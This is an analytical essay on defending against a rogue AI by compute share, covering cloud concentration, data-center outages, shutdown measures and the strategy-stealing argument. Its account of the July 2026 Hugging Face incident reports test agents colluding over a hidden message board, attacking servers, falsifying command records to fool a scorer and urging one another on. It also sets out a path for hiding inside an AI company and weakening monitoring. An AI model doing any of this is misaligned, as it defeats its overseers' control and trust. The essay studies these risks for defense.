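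Once they knew the attacker was an AI, players in all four exercises wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They thought the government had little ability to shut down selected machines without shutting down everything, and that it lacked a response plan and a way to analyze an unfamiliar AI quickly. Much of the necessary expertise was in private AI companies, and the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information. In one exercise, players pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised the communications they needed to organize a response.

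Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five plans that players wanted, and none concerns allocating compute. The closest is a plan to keep AI research going during an attack so that the government could quickly develop and deploy AI for cyberdefense. The players apparently saw AI as part of the defense but did not consider whose chips it would run on.

These exercises are limited evidence of the government's real readiness. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. The exercises were designed to produce lists of missing capabilities, so those lists were an expected result. If a classified plan existed, the players probably could not have discussed it. The exercises also took place more than a year ago.

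But Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three writers connected with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, came to similar conclusions later that year in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They call for dedicated teams and resources to be in place before an AI escapes human control, with legislation to support them. They also say that the national security agencies can make little use of the most powerful models, mainly because the agencies lack the computing infrastructure and cannot buy or approve new technology quickly. If that is still true, the agencies might take weeks to start using 100,000 chips that a company offered the government on the first day of a crisis.

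## Concentration in a few companies as strength and weakness

Defenders can redirect compute faster when only a few companies own it. Five companies hold about 71% of the world's AI compute, so in principle their chief executives could agree on a response in one call. If that share were split among owners with the equivalent of 1,000 H100 chips each, a government would have to reach more than 11,000 of them.

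Large cloud companies also keep central records, since they bill every customer. Suppose a rogue AI rents 10,000 H100e under 50 false names. An analyst at a large company that hosts all 50 accounts may notice that they behave alike, but if the accounts are spread across 50 small companies, nobody sees more than one of them. Large companies can also afford strong security and engineering teams, and they can close a customer's accounts or patch their own software everywhere at once.

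Smaller companies may have to rely on the largest ones for computing power to defend themselves. After the July attack on its servers, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*. At the spot price, $100 million would rent about 6,000 H100s for a year, or a third of a percent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

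But concentrated ownership also makes the defense depend more on each company. If Google refused to take part, about a quarter of the world's compute would be unavailable to the defense. An accident, a physical attack or a compromise from within can also affect more compute at once.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

A single software defect at AWS, Amazon's cloud company, caused the most disruptive outage of 2025. The technology company Ookla counted more than 17 million user reports about it worldwide, according to TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025). The German broadcaster DW says the outage also affected Signal, a messaging app that people might well need to organize a response to a rogue AI.

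The failure began in northern Virginia at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19 and lasted 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that two copies of a program were updating the network addresses of a database that many other AWS services depend on. The slower copy replaced a new set of addresses with an old one, and the faster copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date. The database now had no address, and the software could not repair the mistake.

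Engineers found the source of the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in under three hours. By then, the system that manages AWS's servers had lost contact with many of them, and it broke down under the load of reconnecting. AWS had no established procedure for this. Machines already running kept running, but customers had trouble starting new ones for 14 hours.

A failure like this would favor a rogue AI that had already rented machines in the region, because it could keep working while the defenders struggled to start their own. The defenders might also have trouble stopping the rogue's machines, because AWS's ordinary shutdown commands apparently depend on the same contact with the servers.

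The damage was temporary and mostly confined to one region. An outage of this length could deprive defenders of most of the first day of a crisis, but it would hardly affect what they could do over three months. Having a single owner also helped, since AWS could disable the faulty program worldwide afterwards without asking anyone.

### Strikes on data centers in the Gulf

Iranian drones damaged three AWS data centers on March 1, 2026. Amazon said that drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged infrastructure there, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Some reports say all three sites were hit directly. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, considers the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according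 to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

Cloud companies divide each region into zones, which are separate data centers that back one another up. This backup works when a fire or power cut disables one building. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that it failed in the Gulf because the strikes damaged several sites at once.

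Six months later, the Bahrain region was still effectively offline, and AWS said it could not recover data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones, as Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. But most customers had moved to other AWS regions, using backups or data they could still reach. A small cloud company with all its machines in Bahrain would have had nowhere to move its customers. The main weakness was keeping backups close together, which a large owner with sites on several continents can more easily avoid.

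Data centers are easy to damage. Kahn (2026) points out in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that their cooling units and generators stand in the open and that their fences and cameras protect against people on the ground. Still, an attacker would have to destroy about 27 sites as large as Colossus 1 to halve the 16 million H100e in operation. The more realistic danger is that defenders put their emergency work in one place. In the illustrative figures for mobilizable compute, they have 240,000 H100e after a week, which would all fit in Colossus 1.

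A rogue AI is unlikely to have its own drones, but it could benefit from a war between others. Defensive work may also attract attacks. Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported enemy military and intelligence activities, and the US military does use AWS. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies critical infrastructure at King's College London, told Fortune that, based on many conversations with senior officials, "basically no one is thinking about these risks in a systematic way."

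### Seven hundred agents on OpenAI's machines

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was much larger than the first reports suggested. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk, investigated it at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The attack lasted six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

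The agents ran on OpenAI's research infrastructure, in tests the company had started. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents pooled the computing power of evaluations that were meant to be separate. OpenAI was therefore paying for the computing power used in the attack, although it probably rented the chips from a cloud company.

OpenAI did not know about the breach for about a week. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. It connected the tests to the breach on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had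 already done so (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI then quarantined the weights of the main model involved and paused some of its training.

These agents were not a rogue AI in the full sense, because OpenAI could stop them once it knew. They were also trying to cheat on a test, not to seize power. They already had a way to produce the test's answers, and most of the agents that joined the attack did so to learn how to fool the automatic scorer.

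### Owning compute and controlling what runs on it

Counts of chips by owner show who has the legal right to decide what runs on them. In July, OpenAI had that right throughout, but for days it did not know how part of its compute was being used. A rogue AI inside a large company may be able to use the company's chips instead of acquiring its own.

It also wouldn't need a large share of the company's chips. Under the earlier assumptions, one H100e can run about 15 coding agents, so 700 agents need fewer than 50 H100e, or about 0.003% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Even if each agent had needed a whole H100, the share would have been 0.04%, too small to notice in the company's total use. The largest of the three illustrative rogue fleets would take up about 6%.

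If a share f of the legitimate actors' stock S works for the rogue AI, which also has R chips of its own, the resource ratio becomes

(1 − f)S / (fS + R).

The table gives the ratio for a rogue AI with no chips of its own.

| Compute that works for the rogue AI | Share of 16 million H100e | Resource ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 6% of what OpenAI uses | 0.6% | About 150 to 1 |
| All that OpenAI uses | 11% | 8 to 1 |
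| All that the five leading developers use | 38% | 1.6 to 1 |
| All that the five hyperscalers own | 71% | 1 to 2.4 |

A rogue AI would have more compute than defenders only if it controlled more than half the world's supply. That would take a flaw shared by systems at many companies, and much of this compute runs systems that choose videos and advertisements, which are unlikely to turn against anyone. But defenders cannot use all their compute at once. If they can mobilize only 240,000 H100e in the first week, a rogue AI could match them with 1.5% of the world's compute, or about 14% of what OpenAI uses.

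A rogue AI would have difficulty using that much in secret, because 240,000 H100s rent for about $4 billion a year and the company would notice they were missing. It might therefore stay small until it could interfere with the company's records and monitoring. Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators, describes such a path in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Agents first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to find it. They then recruit newer and more capable models while the company unknowingly keeps supplying compute and hands over more of its work. Eventually the agents control the company's AI development, by which time governments and armies may depend on its systems.

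In August 2026, Cotra thought frontier agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. This is a personal judgment, and each later step could fail. But the July agents did try to falsify records, and more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained a false record of at least one command. These were crude tests that a reader could easily spot, and the investigators saw no case in which agents managed to alter the original records afterwards. However, the agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer, and Cotra suspects they could have hidden much better from people if they had tried.

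### Switching off machines and switching models

Owners can cut power to their own machines without a warrant or a foreign government's help, so there are fewer legal obstacles to stopping a rogue AI inside a company than one scattered across hacked servers. In the July case, stopping the tests ended the agents' access to OpenAI's compute. But the owner first has to know that something is wrong, and somebody has to have the authority to act.

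OpenAI fell short on both counts. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, nearly eight weeks before the company began stopping the tests. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The company's organization and monitoring caused the delay, not the law.

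OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That seems fast enough for an attack like this one, in which the agents took just under 13 hours to gain administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI improved that monitoring with hindsight, and the monitoring relies on reading the agents' written reasoning, which a more careful rogue AI might falsify.

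The second reply is that different companies run different models, so one flaw should not make them all go rogue. This variety helped in July, when Hugging Face switched to a Chinese open-weight model after American ones refused to help. Defense One's *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* names OpenAI's models, rather than Claude, as the ones that refused. But Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents within weeks of OpenAI's, so rival developers may well be producing models with the same flaw.

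Variety among models protects less against a flaw when the models share its cause. Suppose five developers' models each have a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw. If the chances are independent, all five models have the flaw in only one case in 100,000. If there is also a 1% chance that a training method common to all five causes the flaw, they all have it in about one case in 100, which is a thousand times as often.

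Even copies of the same model don't always act together. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board did not join the attack on Hugging Face. Some declined because they considered it wrong, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data. OpenAI also found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the main model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A flaw found in testing may therefore not appear in the copies that serve customers.

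On the other hand, agents could persuade one another. One hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to. OpenAI lists this tendency to adopt other agents' goals among the causes of the incident. A rogue AI might gain followers in the same way, even if they didn't all start with the same flaw.

### What dispersed ownership would change

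| Kind of failure | A few large owners | Many small owners |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | One defect can disrupt a region, but experts can repair it within hours | Most failures stay small, unless the owners use the same software |
| Physical attack | Large sites are attractive targets, but work can move to other regions | Each site matters less, but an owner with one site may lose everything |
| Compromise from within | A rogue AI could reach a vast amount of compute, but one company can shut it out | Each owner has little to take, but monitoring is weaker and nobody sees the whole pattern |

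Compromise from within is the hardest case to judge. Suppose a rogue AI has a 5% chance of gaining hidden control of any one owner's compute, independently of the others. If five equal owners hold the 16 million H100e, there is a 77% chance that it gets nothing and a 23% chance that it gets at least 3.2 million. If 1,000 equal owners hold them, it will almost certainly get close to 800,000, eight times the largest rogue fleet. That compute would be split among about 50 places, making it less useful for training and harder for defenders to find. If small owners are worse at security, as seems likely, the rogue AI would get even more.

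Dispersed ownership therefore makes the worst outcome less likely but a fairly bad one almost certain. It offers much less protection if the owners all depend on one supplier. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers in hospitals, banks and airports around the world. These organizations had different owners but had all installed the same program. Defenders might gain more from running different models and monitoring systems within the large companies than from dividing the same chips among more owners.

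## Cutting off power, cooling and networks

AI chips need electricity and cooling, and they need a network connection to affect anything outside their building. Legitimate actors run nearly all the power stations, pipelines and cables, so they could try to stop a rogue AI by cutting off its power, cooling or network connection, although their own chips need these too.

### How quickly computing stops

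A data center that loses its grid connection normally keeps running. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, explains in its *Incident Review* that batteries take over at once and last long enough for a generator to start. Some sites use a spinning flywheel instead of batteries. Generators need up to 10 seconds to start, according to Mission Critical's *What’s hiding in high density deployments*.

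On July 22, 2026, a power line failed in Northern Virginia, and data centers drawing about 3,800 MW left the grid without warning and switched to backup power. That is twice the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, says it was the largest such event in its history.

After that, running time depends on fuel. According to *Diesel vs Gas Generator*, sites store enough diesel for 24 to 72 hours or more, while gas generators run for as long as the pipeline does. There is no agreed standard, and a BloombergNEF analyst says in *Data Centers’ Use of Diesel Generators for Backup Power Is Commonplace—and Problematic* that some business leaders in Texas are considering 50 to 100 hours. Authorities who cut only the grid connection might therefore wait days for the computing to stop.

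Modern AI chips can shut down within seconds of losing cooling. According to Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection*, a high-power chip can reach its temperature limit in under a second after the coolant pumps stop, and then shuts itself down. Vertiv sells equipment to prevent this, but Wild (2026), in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, describes simulations with similar results. Without backup power for the pumps or a store of cold water, temperatures passed the industry's limits within seconds. With enough stored water, a liquid-cooled system stayed within its limits throughout the power failure. The Uptime Institute (2023) said data centers in general could tolerate a cooling failure for minutes rather than seconds.

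Stopping the coolant is a risky way to shut down machines that defenders want back, because nearby memory and power components may overheat. Staff inside the building can shut the machines down more safely by opening the breakers between the servers and the backup power.

If someone cuts the fiber links, the chips keep computing, but an AI running on them can no longer copy itself elsewhere or direct other machines unless it finds another connection. This may be better than cutting the power when investigators want to examine the contents of the machines' working memory, which are lost when the power goes off.

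| What fails | What takes over | When computing stops |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Batteries, then generators | When the fuel runs out, often after one to three days |
| Grid connection and generators | Batteries | Usually within minutes |
| Cooling | Backup pumps or stored cold water, at some sites | Within seconds at the most vulnerable sites |
| Fiber links | Other connections, if there are any | It continues, but the site is isolated |

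### How much power a rogue fleet needs

By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI's 1.9 GW supported about 1,743,000 H100e, or roughly 1.1 kW each. The 90% interval for the number of chips gives a range of 0.9 to 1.5 kW. The earlier figures of 1.5, 15 and 145 MW for the three rogue fleets assumed that every chip was an H100. OpenAI also has newer chips, which do more computing per watt, so a fleet of hacked H100s would draw power closer to the earlier figures.

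The table uses 1.1 kW per H100e. For diesel, it assumes that generators burn about 70 gallons per megawatt-hour.

| Rogue fleet (H100e) | Power | Average American homes using as much | Diesel per day without the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1 MW | 860 | 1,850 gallons |
| 10,000 | 11 MW | 8,600 | 18,500 gallons |
| 100,000 | 110 MW | 86,000 | 185,000 gallons |

One large tanker truck holds about 9,000 gallons, enough to run the smallest fleet for almost five days. The largest would need about 20 trucks a day, and police could easily stop them. Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* argues that refueling a 500 MW data center during an outage is nearly impossible. The company sells backup power and criticizes diesel, but the number of trucks required supports its point.

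A fleet of 100,000 H100e in one place would be conspicuous almost anywhere. According to *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), when data centers in Virginia dropped off the grid in July 2024, about 60 separate connections lost between 2 and 85 MW each. The fleet's 110 MW load would have been larger than any of these. A load of 11 MW is ordinary for a data center but would be unusual for a furniture warehouse. The smallest fleet's power use could pass for that of a small factory.

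The same 110 MW spread over 1,000 sites is only 110 kW per site, less than a single rack of Nvidia's newest chips can draw. Each power company might see only a few of the sites. If the rogue AI rents or hacks chips in other companies' data centers, its electricity use may not stand out even if the total is large, because the chips would draw about the same power for any customer.

METR concluded in 2024 that authorities would probably find it impractical to locate and shut down hidden clusters run by AI agents with expert hacking skills. Its researchers disagreed about whether minimally capable rogue agents would ever reach more than 10,000 H100 equivalents.

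### Three ways to reach an AI everywhere at once

If defenders cannot find the sites, they might consider measures that affect all of them. Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. The paper assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. It concludes that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable. Vermeer told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering how well they would work.

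The most destructive method is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead exploding in space could produce a field of up to 50,000 volts per meter on the ground. This field would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimeter long, which could destroy small electronic components. But a windowless building with metal sides weakens the field tenfold. One explosion would also create a field above three-quarters of the maximum over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering a tenth of the world's land at that strength would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

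Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do to real equipment without setting one off. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be fairly well shielded and the power grid may be more vulnerable. If so, a rogue AI in a data center with generators could keep running for days while the people trying to stop it lost electricity. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and launch one of their own.

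The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew these announcements at once, almost the entire internet would become unreachable. To do this, the US government would need control of nearly all these companies, but most are probably based abroad.

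The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, may be an easier target. Twelve organizations run its 13 root servers. Nine of the organizations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But stored copies of the records would keep many names working for about a day, and a rogue AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

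Crews could also disconnect the equipment by hand. More than 1,000 exchange points connect networks, and companies operate or plan over 600 submarine cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but domestic lines, satellites and private cables would offer other routes.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from the infected machines, without using the internet to coordinate. The defenders' own agents would lose access to many of the logs and systems they needed, so much of the compute the defenders could mobilize would go unused.

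Vermeer considers specialized AI tools relatively more likely to work, though still highly speculative. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would break into infected machines and delete the rogue AI. People would have to restrict the hunter to keep control of it, which might leave it too weak to win.

Vermeer suggests an answer to this problem that is close to the offset argument. The hunter's restrictions might be outweighed by its ability to run on whole data centers while the rogue AI has to scrounge for machines. But extra compute helps the hunter only if the machines the rogue AI occupies still have flaws to find, and the rogue AI could fix them.

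### Tracking chips and threatening data centers

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that governments track advanced AI chips by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and using security features that reveal where a chip is. This would help against a rogue AI that buys smuggled chips, but much less against one that hacks or rents chips, because those chips are still where the inventory lists them.

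The same paper proposes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. A state that tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, or risked losing control of it, could expect rivals to disable its project. Rivals might secretly interfere with training or, at the extreme, physically attack data centers. The threat is meant to discourage states from starting the most dangerous projects.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded with several objections in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr later restated them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war and that there is no obvious point at which to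 attack, so each side might strike because it had misread the other.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centers are easier to observe than better algorithms, which may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials in January 2025 by how good it was, although its developers had used much less computing power than American labs. A state could also make the opposite mistake and attack a rival that was buying chips for an ordinary cloud service. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better hardware and algorithms would probably make any such deterrence temporary.

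Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They think deterrence can work without precise limits and only has to last until states can verify one another's behavior. They also point out that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground.

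That last point applies much more strongly to a state than to a rogue AI that has escaped, because a state has a few enormous sites, while an escaped AI might have 10,000 chips scattered across other people's buildings. MAIM could still help by making governments more careful before an escape. Mazarr proposes instead that a country hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, which would protect it from foreign attacks but could make it harder to shut down if a rogue AI took it over.

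### Most large sites belong to the defenders

Cutting off power, cooling or networks works best on large sites with known addresses, and most of those belong to legitimate actors. If a shutdown removes a share d of the defenders' compute and a share r of the rogue AI's, the resource ratio becomes

old ratio × (1 − d) / (1 − r).

A shutdown improves the defenders' relative position only if it removes a larger share of the rogue AI's compute (r) than of their own (d). Suppose 60% of the middle rogue fleet is in one data center with 100,000 H100e, or 0.6% of the world's operating stock. Switching off that site would raise the ratio of defender to rogue compute from 1,600 to 1 to about 4,000 to 1. If the defenders did not know where the fleet was and switched off everything the five hyperscalers own, they would lose 71% of their compute. Even if this stopped half the rogue fleet, the ratio would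 fall to about 930 to 1.

Defenders might still be right to accept a worse ratio in order to interrupt an attack under way. But half of the middle fleet is 5,000 H100e, enough to run about 75,000 agents, so the attack might well continue.

The prospects are best when the rogue AI is still inside its developer's data center, because all its chips are then at known sites.

### Who could give the order

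Measures with a wider reach do more harm to bystanders, and it is harder to find one person with the authority to order them. The nuclear pulse is an exception to the second point, since the US President alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. This table describes the situation in the United States.

| Measure | Who could order it | Who else would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off one's own servers | The owner | Customers using those servers |
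| Cutting all power to someone else's site | A court or the government, with a suitable legal basis | Everyone who depends on the site |
| Deleting the AI from other people's computers | A court within the country; abroad, the host government or possibly the military | Owners of computers damaged by mistake |
| Shutting down the global internet | Nobody alone | Banks, hospitals, emergency services and most businesses |
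| Nuclear electromagnetic pulse | The President | Whole countries, through damaged power grids and possibly nuclear war |

Governments have some precedent for acting on other people's computers. In 2021 a US court let the FBI delete hackers' programs from hundreds of private email servers without asking the owners first. A 1934 law also lets the US President close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one, but it is uncertain how the law applies to the modern internet, and it gives no power over foreign companies.

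Power companies have some influence over large sites too. According to Cummins, a generator maker, some utilities require new data centers to join programs that cut their use of grid power at busy times. The data centers can comply by running their own generators, so these programs don't give utilities a way to stop the computing.

Cutting off many sites at once could also harm the grid. In the Virginia event of July 2026, the first 2,970 MW of load to disconnect caused a jump in voltage that made another 1,099 MW disconnect. PJM rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes, but a government planning a larger shutdown would need to do it in stages. That would give a rogue AI time to move.

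Vermeer recommends planning with other countries before a crisis, so that authorities could respond quickly in their own regions instead of relying on one global measure. Those authorities would still have to find the rogue AI's machines, but they could switch off the ones they found without first negotiating who was allowed to.

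## Whether a larger share makes up for a slower response

The offset argument's fifth premise is that a large enough advantage in resources makes up for slower, rule-bound action. The best theoretical case for this premise is a symmetry argument by AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, which fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano later built on.

### The symmetry argument

Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an AI with goals of its own controls 1%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group does as well as the AI, people keep 99%.

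Taylor proves a version of this in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In such a game, the players' actions, together with some unknown fact about the world, determine how the players divide a fixed total. The game is symmetric if two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. If a coalition in a symmetric game has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, and knows the other side's policy, it can get an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever the unknown fact is.

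In the proof, the large coalition divides itself into k − 1 groups the size of its opponent. Each group independently picks its actions with the same probabilities as the opponent, whose policy may involve chance, such as attacking on a random day. By symmetry, each group expects as much as the opponent does, so the opponent expects at most 1/k. The groups don't have to coordinate with one another, which helps because, as Taylor points out, a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

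At a ratio of 160 to 1, the defenders would expect to keep at least 99.4%. The theorem guarantees them only two-thirds at 2.4 to 1, the illustrative ratio of the compute they could mobilize to the largest rogue fleet after a week.

A majority can do much better than the guarantee, but it can also get less than its proportional share. One commenter on Taylor's post pointed to games in which a majority loses. In one, five people each choose red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, which the smaller group splits. Two allies who choose different colors always win money from the other three, even if those three see the allies' choices first. Three players can't divide evenly into pairs, so one is always left over, but a leftover of this kind hardly matters at 160 to 1.

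More importantly, the theorem is about averages. An expected share of 99% could mean keeping 99% for certain, or a 99% chance of keeping everything and a 1% chance of losing it all.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Real contests are not symmetric, so the argument needs a further premise. The premise, from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019), is roughly that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with ours) could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it.

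The strategy-stealing assumption says only that legitimate actors have a strategy as good as the rogue AI's. Its name is slightly misleading, because nobody has to watch the AI and imitate it. For example, the assumption implies that if a rogue AI could make a fortune by trading shares, a law-abiding AI with the same starting money could make one too. Christiano has explained that he assumes this for the sake of argument and sees making it true as a research goal, without claiming that it already holds.

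Christiano lists eleven ways it could fail. Several concern the help people get from their own AIs. If developers can build AIs that are good at pursuing some simple goal, but cannot get them to pursue what people really want, the unaligned side gets more useful thinking from every chip.

Other failures come from human vulnerability. People need food, clean air and hospitals, so an AI that needs none of these can threaten them with a plague, and they have no equivalent threat to make in return. It could also manipulate the people who give a well-behaved AI its instructions.

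An unaligned AI may also accept risks that people refuse. Withers makes a similar point about cyberattacks, where AI tools are unreliable and an attacker who doesn't mind collateral damage loses less when they go wrong. An AI may also coordinate more easily, since it and its copies can act on a single plan while 99 groups of people disagree about what to do.

Finally, people spend most of their resources on current consumption. If an AI with 1% of all resources invests everything in future influence, and the people with the other 99% invest a tenth of theirs, the AI makes about 9% of the total investment. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic argument.

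That reply works only if the difference in spending doesn't compound. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models AIs that can give part of their income to humans. AIs that give nothing grow faster than those that give, and a single AI below a certain level of alignment is enough to eventually push total gifts down to a threshold. But this compounding is slow. If a rogue AI's resources grew by 20% a year and the defenders' grew by 10% because they spent the rest on people, the rogue AI would need 58 years to catch up from a 160-to-1 disadvantage. In a crisis lasting weeks, vulnerability, recklessness and poor coordination matter much more than this difference in growth.

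### AIs that defer to fallible people

Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI alignment, objected in the discussion of Christiano's post that an AI under human control inherits its users' mistakes. Alignment researchers want AIs to be corrigible, roughly meaning that they accept correction and leave their users in charge. An unaligned AI can follow a plan that no human understands, but a corrigible one may be unable to because its user would not recognize the plan as good.

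Christiano replied that a user could give an AI a broader instruction than "start a car company", such as to make money and ensure that the user keeps control of it. The AI could then choose the means, using everything unaligned AIs know about which resources are valuable.

Wei Dai objected that some of Christiano's earlier examples were much narrower, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano had narrow preferences in mind when arguing that the AI would be safe and broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow examples described steps in training, and that the finished AI would follow what users would prefer after reflection. Another participant, riceissa, pointed out that people often disagree with what they would think after reflection, so the actual user might well be unhappy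 with what the AI did.

In a crisis, defenders may have to choose between speed and control. Suppose a defensive AI advises a cloud company to shut down a region that serves forty hospitals, for reasons that would take an engineer two days to check. The company could avoid the delay by letting the AI act on its prediction of what the engineer would conclude, but then nobody would have checked whether the AI is trustworthy. Christiano's reply shows that deference need not make an AI stupid, but not that people could safely let the AI act before checking its reasoning.

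### What a well-behaved AI would be allowed to do

Byrnes has warned that even if people trusted a defensive AI's judgment, they might not permit the AI to act on it. The AI might find copies of the rogue on servers in twelve countries and know how to delete them all within an hour, but doing so without permission would be a crime in most of those countries.

A passage from Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, quoted by a reader, Max Ra, lists what out-of-control AIs can do that good ones cannot. They can steal, deceive people, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. Defenders could technically do most of these things too but wouldn't want to, because starting a pandemic, for example, would harm the people a government is trying to protect.

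*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that a rogue AI might gain power without breaking any law, for example by manipulating people, and an AI police force would then have no grounds to act. If a powerful defending AI broke the law to stop it, the backlash might be so strong that the defending AI would itself have to take over to continue.

Legislatures could change the rules beforehand to authorize specific defensive acts, and governments running such AIs would have more legal freedom than companies. The same post warns that looser rules could threaten citizens, and that legislators may not pass them unless the public already understands the danger from rogue AI. But in the first days, defenders mostly need to search their own logs, close accounts and isolate their own machines, which the owners can largely authorize now.

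### A first strike that nobody sees coming

Critics have also objected that some strategies work only for whoever uses them first. A rogue AI might stay hidden until it can disable its opponents in a single attack. The defenders would then learn of the strategy too late to use it.

Supporters can answer that the assumption doesn't require defenders to see a move before copying it, so they could in principle strike first, and with far more force. But they would have to know that there was an opponent and where it was, and the first half of the rogue AI's strategy is to hide. Companies and governments cannot hide in the same way, because their addresses are public. Taylor's theorem has the same weakness, since the majority must know its opponent's policy in order to match it.

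Legitimate actors also have an incentive to strike early. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that if many groups control very powerful AIs, the vicious ones may attack while the better ones hope for peace. In a later edit, its author expects the first groups with such AIs to act before the technology spreads, even at some risk. This would answer the first-strike objection, since the defenders would be the ones attacking first, but they would abandon most of the legal limits that distinguish them from a rogue AI.

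The objection is strongest if a single attack, prepared in secret, can decide the outcome. If the rogue AI can only grow and do damage gradually, the defenders have time to respond, and the question is how much time they have.

### How much delay a ratio pays for

A rogue fleet that doubles every T days catches up with a constant stock R times its size in

T × log₂(R) days,

where log₂(R) is the number of doublings needed. The table uses the full operating stock of 16 million H100e.

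| Rogue fleet (H100e) | Starting ratio | Doubling every day | Every 3 days | Every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16,000 to 1 | 14 days | 42 days | 419 days |
| 10,000 | 1,600 to 1 | 11 days | 32 days | 319 days |
| 100,000 | 160 to 1 | 7 days | 22 days | 220 days |

Zhou and Freeman thought small self-replicating models could double within days, but Air and colleagues note that current systems may lack any persistent motivation to replicate.

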